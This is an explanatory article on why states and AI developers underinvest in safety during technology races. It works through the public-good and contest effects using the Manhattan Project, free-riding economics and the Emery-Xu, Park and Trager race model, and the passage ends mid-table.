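# Why states underinvest in safety during a technology race: the public-good effect

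## Safety, shared harm and technology races

The public-good effect is one reason why a state that develops a dangerous technology may take less care than the world as a whole would want. Making the technology safer takes money and time, all of which the developing state must supply. If an accident would also harm other countries, those countries share the benefit of the safety work without contributing to it. The less of the benefit the developing state keeps relative to what it puts in, the weaker its reason to put safety ahead of performance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, named the effect in a model of two states racing to build something like a new biological weapon or a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. Economists had worked out the underlying logic long before, using examples such as lighthouses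 and streetlights.

Writers on technology races often begin with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would create unprecedented heat. This might make nitrogen in the air fuse and release more heat, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

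Everyone on Earth would have suffered if an atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, but one government weighed that risk in secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that a single nation should have decided on behalf of humanity whether the risk had been checked thoroughly enough. That government also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton and Oppenheimer saw no option but to keep building while they tried to work out the risk. American caution alone would not have made anyone safe, because, as Ord points out, a secret German test could have started the same fire if Teller was right.

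Accounts differ on how long physicists worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others stayed anxious until after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a similar account in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But in a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, says that his own calculation made ignition look incredibly unlikely and that Teller quickly came round. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured the relevant reaction rates, and that Teller and two colleagues set out the argument against ignition in a classified report only in the year after the test. Bethe's memory probably deserves more weight on what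 the physicists believed, because he was in the group and checked Teller's idea himself. The episode is therefore a good example of one state handling a risk that everybody shared, but a rather poor example of a state knowingly giving up safety for speed.

### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep other people from enjoying, whether or not they paid for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first condition to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A streetlight, unlike a grain of rice, meets both conditions, because it also shines on neighbours who paid nothing, and their use of the light doesn't dim it for those who paid. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which may include anything a government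 provides.

The neighbour's free light is an externality, an effect on someone who had no part in the decision. Externalities can be welcome, like the light, or unwelcome, like smoke from a factory.

Goods of this kind tend to be in short supply, and the encyclopedia shows why with two people, Bob and Sally, who would each value a local radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, since he gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and zero instead of a loss of 50 if she doesn't. The same reasoning applies to Sally, so the town has no radio station, although both would prefer to share the cost of one. Their joint refusal is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own.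 Enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

Restraint can also be a contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where people pool resources, such as volunteering for military service, from cases where they hold back, such as limiting pollution. Safety in a technology race involves both, because a state pays for tests and containment and also refrains from using the technology until it has the test results.

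### When safety is a public good

Protection from a burning atmosphere meets both conditions. Protecting Argentina would not have made Australia any less safe, and the United States could not have made Trinity safe for Americans alone. Some later safety work also met both conditions. Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee got a dedicated particle accelerator in the early 1950s so that physicists could measure the nitrogen reactions properly. The United States paid for this work, although a mistake about those reactions would have killed people everywhere.

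How much states can free-ride on each other's safety spending depends largely on how far the harm can spread. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two accidents in biological research. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory caused an outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that, by their count, killed over 100 people. The influenza virus behind the 1977–78 epidemic probably also came from a laboratory, and it spread easily across borders. Tighter containment at Sverdlovsk would have been a public good within the city, but it would have protected almost no one outside the Soviet Union, so other states had almost nothing to free-ride on. Tighter containment of the influenza virus would have protected people in every country, including those that spent nothing on it.

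In many cases, the harm is only partly shared. Ord describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The error greatly enlarged the irradiated area and caused an international incident, but it did not endanger most of the world.

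The internalised share is the fraction of the total benefit of a state's safety effort that the state itself receives or counts. If an accident would hurt only the state's own people, and the government cares about them fully, the share is 1. A government that gives its own citizens little weight may be careless even with a purely domestic risk, as Sverdlovsk illustrates. For a disaster that kills everyone, the share can be small. In the 1940s, the United States had about 140 million of the world's roughly 2.3 billion people, so a government that counted only American lives would have counted about 6 percent of those at risk.

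Six percent of the harm from a global catastrophe is still a great deal, and Compton's reaction showed no sign that he was discounting the rest. In the textbook case of pollution, by contrast, the factory's owner may live upwind and suffer nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AI of general, human-like ability, notes that a shared catastrophe strikes the competitors as well as outsiders, so the internalised share of the harm is low but not zero. Some harms from today's AI are closer to the pollution case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of them fall on third parties, such as the victims of fabricated intimate images, and that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

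### A state with no rival

A short calculation shows how the internalised share affects what a state does. Suppose that one state has the technology and nobody is racing it. Let s stand for the amount of safety it provides. Each unit of s lowers the disaster risk, which is the probability that deploying the technology causes a harm shared by all states, and this reduction is worth b to all states taken together. The developing state keeps a share θ of that benefit. Its costs are cs²/2, which means that the first precautions are cheap and each further one is dearer than the last. At any level s, a little more safety costs c × s per unit. The state's own net gain is therefore

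θbs − cs²/2.

The state does best to keep adding safety for as long as the next bit brings it more than it costs. It stops when θb = cs, which gives

s = θb/c.

If the states decided together, they would count the whole benefit, so they would want the developer to keep adding safety until b = cs, which gives s = b/c.

Suppose b = 100, c = 20 and θ = 0.2. A state acting alone provides 0.2 × 100/20 = 1 unit of safety, while the best amount for all states together is 100/20 = 5 units.

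| | State decides alone (s = 1) | Best for all states (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | 10 | 250 |
| Benefit to the state | 20 | 100 |
| Benefit to other states | 80 | 400 |
| Net result for the state | +10 | −150 |
| Net result for all states | +90 | +250 |

Raising safety from 1 unit to 5 would leave the developer 160 worse off and everyone else 320 better off. The world would gain overall, but a government that counts only its own gains and losses will stay at 1 unit, a fifth of the best level for the world. This happens even though the state bears no malice and knows exactly how dangerous the technology is.

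A greater danger does not close the gap either. If b doubles to 200, the state responds by providing more, but its 2 units are still only a fifth of the 10 that would be best for the world.

That exact proportion depends on the shape of the cost curve. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of economics lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, works through a case in which two people benefit equally from a good and each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. One of them acting alone buys a quarter of a unit, while 1 unit would maximise their combined welfare. That person keeps half of the benefit but provides only a quarter of the best amount. We can predict that a state will underinvest more confidently than we can predict by how much, though a state with enough at stake might pay for every precaution available, leaving no shortfall.

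The figure of 5 units follows from the condition that Samuelson set out in 1954. The efficient amount of a public good is the amount at which the sum of what all beneficiaries would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Their willingness to pay is added up because one unit serves everybody at once, whereas a loaf of bread feeds only whoever buys it, so each buyer's own willingness to pay has to match the price. According to the lecture notes, if the sum is above the cost, a little more of the good would leave everyone better off, provided they divided the bill sensibly. If the sum is below the cost, a little less would. When the state in the example stops at 1 unit, all states together would pay at a rate of 100 per unit for additional safety, which the developer could supply for 20.

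### Adding a race

So far we have considered only the money a state spends on safety. In a race against a rival, a state that invests in safety also loses ground. Safety work takes researchers and months away from improving performance, and a slower or more cautious project is more likely to finish second. The safety-performance tradeoff is the amount of performance in the race that a state gives up for each unit of safety.

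Stafford and colleagues find the same tradeoff in decisions about weapons that already exist. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, so that they could respond even if communications broke down. He knew this made it more likely that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war by accident. A faster response would have served the United States and its allies, but the added risk of an unintended war also fell on the Soviet Union and neutral countries.

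Two separate effects reduce a state's safety effort. The public-good effect occurs because the state keeps less of the benefit of safety relative to what it gives up to provide it. The contest effect occurs because extra performance raises the chance of winning a prize, such as military superiority, prestige or a market. Either effect can occur without the other. If only one state is developing a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere, it has no rival to beat, but most of the people its test would endanger live in other countries. If two states are racing to put astronauts on the Moon, each keeps nearly all the benefit of making its rocket safe, since the lives at risk are those of its own crew, but both may be tempted to launch too early.

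Suppose each unit of safety, besides its ordinary cost, also lowers the value of the state's chances in the race by 10. The state that keeps a fifth of the benefit now stops where 20 = 10 + 20s, at half a unit instead of 1. A state that kept the entire benefit would stop where 100 = 10 + 20s, at 4.5 units instead of 5. The race removes half a unit in both cases, which is half of the first state's safety but only a tenth of the second's. All states together would still want 5 units from the developer, because any chance of winning that one state loses goes to its rival.

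Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the same distinction for frontier AI companies. Each company counts only its own part of the danger that its speed adds, and speed also improves its odds of commercial leadership. If all of them slowed down by the same amount, nobody's odds would change. The fixed charge of 10 is a simplification. In an actual race, the value of a small lead depends on how close the rival is and how much safety the rival is giving up, so one has to solve for both sides' choices at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about governments, which may be more willing to trade safety for progress in AI if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

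In the Manhattan Project, the contest effect appears in the fear of a German bomb, and the public-good effect in the risk to billions of people whom nobody consulted. The contest with Germany cannot fully explain the risks the project took, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the Trinity test went ahead in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose.

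### Where the idea came from

The public-goods half of the theory is much older than the other half. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of personal interest unless the state paid them from a compulsory levy, because ships at sea cannot be charged for the light. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl and the American Howard Bowen, writing in 1943, both understood before Samuelson that to value a public good, one has to add up the beneficiaries' willingness to pay. From the late 1970s, other economists studied patent races, in which firms hurry to be first with an invention, but the danger in those races was mostly wasted money.

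*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up to get ahead, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a catastrophe. The more the teams dislike a rival's success, the more safety they sacrifice. Stafford and colleagues later modeled states that could wait to use a technology until they understood it better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose at every moment how fast to go, from a full pause to top speed.

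Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model, so the state with the better performance does not always win. They also allowed the loser's safety, as well as the winner's, to affect the chance of disaster, and they identified the public-good effect in this second version.

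## The race model: giving up safety to gain speed

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loss from falling behind depends on the safety levels that both states choose, whereas in the earlier example it was fixed. In the base version, only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner's safety affects the disaster risk. The safety weight γ, the winner's weight in overall safety, is therefore 1.

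### Capability, safety and performance

Each state has a capability x, which is how far it could get in the race if it spent nothing on safety. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and it reflects things like national income and military spending. The state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. If it wins and uses the technology, s is the probability that all goes well and 1 − s is the disaster risk. Its performance in the race is

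k = x − s.

A state with a capability of 0.8 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 has a performance of 0.3. Full safety always lowers performance by one unit, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, a less capable state can easily overtake a careful leader by neglecting safety. If μ is 10, the more capable state will usually win however careful it is.

The subtraction assumes that the last precaution slows a project down as much as the first. In practice, a state would probably start with the precautions that slow it down least. Emery-Xu and colleagues called this linear tradeoff restrictive in an August 2023 working paper, though the remark isn't in the journal version. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the tradeoff vary in strength and even disappear. For example, few people would buy an unsafe self-driving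 car, so a carmaker may need safety work to compete at all.

The model also simplifies by assuming that no state can raise its capability by spending more. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. Their own examples make this hard to believe. The Manhattan Project's cost reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and NASA took over 4 percent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. In Jensen and colleagues' model, AI developers instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. With two identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes the race safer only if performance would otherwise grow faster than safety as they bought more. A model with fixed capabilities can't show effects like this, or explain why most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

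### Who wins

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, but it may be unlucky. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Economists call a formula that turns performance into a probability of winning a contest success function, and this one is the logistic version.

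Only the gap between the two performance levels matters. If there is no gap, each state wins half the time. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 20. When m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still looking for a method that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology.

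### What each outcome is worth

A state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is enmity. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain, an enmity of 0.4 means that a competitor regards losing as 40 percent as bad as disaster. If P₂ is the probability that state 2 wins, the expected payoff of state 1 is

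u₁ = s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂.

The model sets the value of a disaster at 0 for both states, which means that a disaster harms them equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this would certainly be true if the atmosphere caught fire, and Bova and colleagues suggest that it could also be true of a smaller disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology. But the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did the United States no harm. If an accident would cripple only the state that caused it, losing the race would be less bad, and both states would have less reason to hurry than they do in the model. And when η is close to 1, defeat in the model is almost as bad as disaster, which is hard to accept if the disaster would kill everyone.

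### How much safety the states choose

Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, both states are in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time.

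Now suppose one of them adds a small amount of safety, ε. In the half of cases where it wins, the probability of success rises by ε, so it gains ε/2.

It also loses ε of performance. To see how this affects its chance of winning, let F(c) be the probability that a state with capability c beats a rival of unknown capability when both are equally safe, allowing for luck. Formally, F is the probability distribution of a state's capability, adjusted for luck in the race. The least capable state possible wins with probability F(0), and the most capable with probability F(μ). These are both one half if luck decides everything, and 0 and 1 respectively if the better performer always wins.

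Giving up ε of performance has the same effect as having ε less capability. It lowers the chance of winning by ε times the slope of F at the state's own capability. Since the state doesn't know its capability, it has to average the slope over all values from 0 to μ. The average slope of a curve is its total rise divided by the distance it covers, so the chance of winning falls by

ε[F(μ) − F(0)]/μ.

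Whenever the state loses a race that it would otherwise have won, it gets (1 − η)s instead of s, which is ηs less. In equilibrium, the gain from a little more safety equals the loss:

ε/2 = ηs × ε[F(μ) − F(0)]/μ.

Cancelling ε and solving for s gives the formula in the journal article:

s* = min{1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])}.

The asterisk marks the equilibrium level, and "min" means the smaller of the two values, because safety can't go above 1.

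In a race with μ = 1, η = 0.9 and m = 10, the most capable state possible would win 93 percent of the time and the least capable 7 percent, so F(μ) − F(0) is 0.86. Both states choose a safety level of about 0.64, and the disaster risk is 36 percent.

### Why both states would prefer more safety

Adding the two states' payoffs together gives

u₁ + u₂ = (2 − η)(s₁P₁ + s₂P₂).

The second bracket is the winner's expected safety, which is at most 1 and equals 1 only if both states choose full safety. So the states' joint payoff is highest at s = 1, whatever the enmity and decisiveness.

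In the example, each state expects a payoff of 0.35 in equilibrium and would expect 0.55 if both were fully safe. Each has an even chance of winning in either case, so cutting safety gives neither an advantage. But full safety isn't stable, because if one state cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, its payoff rises from 0.55 to about 0.57 and its rival's falls to about 0.47. The rival then has a reason to cut as well.

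This shortfall occurs even without free riding. If η is 1, a rival's safe victory is worth no more to a state than a disaster, so neither state benefits from the other's safety. With μ and m as before, both still choose a safety level of only 0.58. The contest effect alone makes safety too low for the competitors themselves, even when we leave out harm to other countries and assume that only the winner's safety matters.

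### Enmity and decisiveness

The formula gives the following disaster risks when μ is 1 and neither state knows any capabilities.

| Enmity (η) | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 23% | 36% | 44% |

Enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, and they suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The technology may also give the winner a very large advantage. By contrast, a slightly better fighter jet gives the winner only a small advantage, so even enemies have little reason to sacrifice safety to build it first.

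Decisiveness lowers safety because it makes speed more useful. When luck matters a lot, a state that cuts corners accepts a greater risk of disaster for only a slightly better chance of winning. At m = 2, cutting corners isn't worthwhile at any of these levels of enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the project became faster and more secretive. This is good evidence that states race harder when they think effort will pay off, but weaker evidence about safety, because publishing physics papers isn't a precaution against accidents.

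### When states know their own capability

A state usually has some idea of how good its own scientists are, even if its rival's work is secret. For this case, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the equilibrium safety of a state with capability x as

s*(x) = min{1, ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η},

where the integral is the area under the curve F(c)^η to the left of x. More capable states choose more safety. A weak state rarely wins, so it rarely benefits from having been careful, and it has more to gain from speed.

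This formula is exact only when the better performer always wins. It uses F(x) as the chance of winning, but F(x) is calculated for two equally safe states, and here a strong state is more careful than a weak one. When luck also affects who wins, the extra caution reduces the strong state's advantage, so the formula is an approximation.

### When the better performer always wins

As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues. With two competitors, a state that knows only its own capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where η is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.19 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one with a capability of 0.95 chooses 0.5.

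If both capabilities are public, the states' safety choices depend on the gap in capability, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard must choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake it, and would gain about that much by winning. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s to the laggard. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/η. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of one third if the gap is 0.3, and can be completely safe if the gap is 0.9 or more. If there is no gap, neither state takes any precautions.

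The next table applies the risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two competitors with an enmity of 0.9.

| What states know | μ = 1 | μ = 1.44 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 65% | 49% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 49% | 27% |

The race is safest when neither state knows any capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for states to know only their own capability or both depends on μ. When states know only their own, a reckless winner is likely only if both are weak. When they know both, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. As μ rises, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so above some value of μ it is safer for states to know only their own capability. A condition in the journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues would put this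 switch at a μ of about 2.8 for this level of enmity, but the risk formulas put it near 1.44.

Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams. Extra teams make the race more dangerous if capabilities are unknown or public. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner of a crowded race is more likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win. This result takes each team's capability as given. Gan describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

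### How luck changes the effect of information

Luck matters most when two states know they are evenly matched. With equal capabilities, the calculation for the first case gives a safety level of 2/(ηm), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the safety level is zero if the better performer always wins, 0.22 when m is 10, and 0.44 when m is 5. A moderate amount of luck therefore removes much of the pressure to match a rival's cuts to safety.

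This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree with the idea that knowing more about a rival is generally dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or close and compete harder. In simulations with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that. The threshold of 6 may be inexact because the private case relies on the approximate formula, but the reason for the switch is convincing.

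The historical evidence for the race model is less convincing. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took a risky path because it thought it was behind, and might not have done so if it had known the truth. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Fear of being behind can't explain why it kept building after that, reaching more than 1,000 by 1965. The example also concerns the number of missiles and doesn't show how carefully either country built or handled them.

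### A single choice

In all these cases, each state chooses its safety level once, whereas real competitors can change theirs after seeing what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a repeated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the result is evidence of how people react to their position in a race, but not of how they treat a danger to others.

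Being able to react can also make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, criticise the model by Armstrong and colleagues for leaving this out. In their model, two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other will stop too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If each finds out only very slowly, a firm gains little by stopping, because its rival carries on without knowing. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their progress for a while.

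These results are compatible with the finding that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous, because Fudenberg and Koh study whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped, not how strong the rival is. Two evenly matched states might be safer if neither knew how close the race was, but each would still need to see the other slow down before relying on its restraint.

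## What changes when the loser's safety also counts

The base version of the race assumes that only the winner uses the technology, so a careless loser harms nobody. But competitors usually run tests during the race, and a test can go wrong whether or not the state running it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Space Race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded about two months later, when the Soviet Union already had one in orbit. A failed rocket endangers few people abroad, but a state losing a race to build a contagious biological weapon could start a pandemic without ever finishing the weapon.

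To allow for this, the second version of the model replaces the winner's safety with a weighted average. If state 1 wins, the probability that all goes well is

γs₁ + (1 − γ)s₂,

and if state 2 wins, the two safety levels swap places. The safety weight γ lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the winner chose a safety level of 0.8 and the loser 0.4. Overall safety is then 0.8 if γ is 1, 0.7 if γ is 0.75 and 0.6 if γ is 0.5.

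The right value of γ depends on the technology. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) discuss the case of AI in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work. If one developer suddenly finds an algorithm that puts it far ahead, the others' systems may be too weak to do much harm, and γ is close to 1. If progress is gradual, the losers also have powerful systems by the end, and γ is closer to 0.5. Emery, Park and Trager also try values below 0.5, where the loser's safety matters more than the winner's. When capabilities are public, risk then falls again as γ gets smaller. They reasonably set this range aside because a state that never deploys the technology is unlikely to be the main source of danger.

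More recent models differ on the same point. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader's technology determines the danger, however close behind the rival is, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes much the same assumption. This resembles a γ of 1. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any of three companies and ruin them all. The companies contribute equally to the danger if they go equally fast, which is more like a γ of 0.5 in a race between two.

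Because the two weights add up to 1, two states that both choose a safety level of s face a disaster risk of 1 − s, whatever the value of γ. In practice, a second state running dangerous tests would probably add to the total danger. The model leaves that out, which makes it less realistic but easier to interpret. If two equally careful states face a higher risk when γ is lower, it must be because they have both chosen less safety.

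### The formula when capabilities are unknown

Suppose again that neither state knows any capabilities, so both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. One of them considers adding a small amount of safety, ε.

If it wins, overall safety rises by γε. If it loses, its extra effort still makes the rival's victory safer, by (1 − γ)ε, but it values a rival's safe victory at only 1 − η. Since each outcome has a probability of one half, the expected gain is

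ε[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]/2.

The cost is still ηs × ε[F(μ) − F(0)]/μ, because two equally safe states have an overall safety of s whoever wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s* = min{1, μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])}.

This is Proposition 6 in the journal article. It differs from the earlier formula only in the bracket in the numerator, which simplifies to 1 − η(1 − γ). At an enmity of 0.9, the bracket equals 1 when γ is 1, 0.775 when γ is 0.75 and 0.55 when γ is 0.5.

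In a race with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 in which the better performer always wins, both states choose a safety level of 0.80 if only the winner's safety counts. They choose 0.62 when γ is 0.75 and 0.44 when γ is 0.5. The disaster risk rises from 20 percent to 38 percent and then to 56 percent, although the technology is no more dangerous and the prize is no larger.

Luck gives much less protection than it did in the base version. With the same μ and η and a decisiveness of 5, the disaster risk is only about 1 percent when γ is 1, but 46 percent when γ is 0.5. Luck weakens the link between performance and victory, so a state gives up less of its chance of winning when it invests in safety, but luck does not restore the benefit that the state loses when γ falls.

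### Why this is a public-good effect

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in safety to the public-good effect. We can check this by working out who benefits when one state adds a unit of safety. We calculated the following shares from the model, and they do not appear in the journal article.

The state itself gains [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]/2, as before. Its rival gains 1 − γ if the rival wins, and γ(1 − η) if the rival loses, so its expected gain is [(1 − γ) + γ(1 − η)]/2. Adding the two gives

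(2 − η)/2,

which does not contain γ. The extra unit also shifts the odds of victory, but this has no effect on the combined payoff of two equally safe states, because one wins whenever the other loses. So γ has no effect on how much safety is worth to the two competitors together. It only affects how they divide the benefit.

| Enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44, better performer always wins | γ = 1 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.5 |
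|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the state from a unit of its own safety | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gain to its rival | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Combined gain | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Internalised share | 91% | 70% | 50% |
| Safety each state chooses | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In general, the internalised share falls from 1/(2 − η) when γ is 1 to one half when γ is 0.5. Safety falls in the same proportion, because the state weighs only its own gain against an unchanged cost. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe γ as the fraction that a state internalises, which is exact only when η is 1. At lower levels of enmity, each state also cares about the other's safe victories.

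The public good here is the safety of whoever wins. A state can't limit the benefit of its precautions to the races it wins. If it contains its dangerous tests properly and then loses, its rival's victory is safer even though the rival did none of the containment work. In their draft, Emery and colleagues call this effect "moral hazard" and compare it to free riding on other countries' cuts in carbon emissions.

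Full safety would still give each state an expected payoff of 0.55. In equilibrium, each gets 0.44 if only the winner's safety counts, and 0.24 if both states' safety counts equally. The shares in the table leave out countries that aren't in the race, so a competitor may keep even less of the total benefit than the table shows.

### Why the effect disappears when enmity is low

The formula is easier to understand if we split it into two parts. Below the ceiling of 1, safety equals

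μ/(2η[F(μ) − F(0)]) − μ(1 − γ)/(2[F(μ) − F(0)]).

Enmity appears only in the first part and the safety weight γ only in the second, so a given fall in γ reduces safety by the same amount at every level of enmity, as Emery and colleagues point out. In the race above, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety by 0.36.

At low enmity, however, the first part is far above 1, so states can lose some of the benefit of precautions and still choose full safety. The next table gives the disaster risk for μ = 1.44 when the better performer always wins.

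| Enmity (η) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 15% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38% | 56% |
| 1 | 28% | 46% | 64% |

At an enmity of 0.7, the race is perfectly safe if only the winner's safety counts, but has a one-in-three chance of disaster if both count equally. At an enmity of 0.5, it stays safe across that whole range.

When η approaches 0, a state doesn't mind who wins as long as nothing goes wrong. It then receives half the total gain from a unit of its own safety, regardless of γ, because it values that unit equally whether it or its rival has it. The rival receives the other half. This is the lowest the internalised share ever gets, yet both states choose full safety because falling behind doesn't hurt them and the model includes no other downside to safety.

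In this model, then, the public-good effect arises only when there is a contest. In general, though, states can underinvest in safety without one. The state with no rival in the earlier example provided too little safety because precautions cost money, and two friendly states that had to pay for laboratories and inspectors would also provide too little.

### When states know their own capability

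A state that knows its own capability also has some idea of whether its safety will count as the winner's or as the loser's. Let

V(x) = γF(x) + (1 − η)(1 − γ)[1 − F(x)].

This is what a unit of safety is worth to a state with capability x. With probability F(x) the state wins and its effort has a weight of γ. Otherwise it loses, its effort has a weight of 1 − γ, and it values the result at 1 − η. Proposition 7 in the journal article gives the equilibrium safety level as

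s*(x) = min{1, ∫V(c)^a dc / V(x)^a}, with a = η / [γ − (1 − η)(1 − γ)].

The integral runs up to x from the lowest capability at which the formula holds. If γ is 1, V equals F and a equals η, so the formula reduces to the earlier one for private information. As before, the formula is exact only when the better performer always wins.

The expression is hard to read, but it becomes simple when η is 1. Then V(x) is γF(x) and a is 1/γ. If the better performer always wins, F(c) is c/μ, and the integral gives

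s*(x) = γx/(1 + γ).

A state with capability x therefore chooses a safety level of x/2 when only the winner's safety counts, and x/3 when the loser's counts equally. With μ = 1.44, the most capable state possible cuts its safety from 0.72 to 0.48.

The disaster risk rises for two reasons. We can separate them by first changing γ while holding the states' choices fixed. The winner's average capability is two thirds of μ, or 0.96, and the loser's is one third, or 0.48.

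| Enmity 1, μ = 1.44 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5, same choices | γ = 0.5, new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a state with capability x | x/2 | x/2 | x/3 |
| Winner's average safety | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
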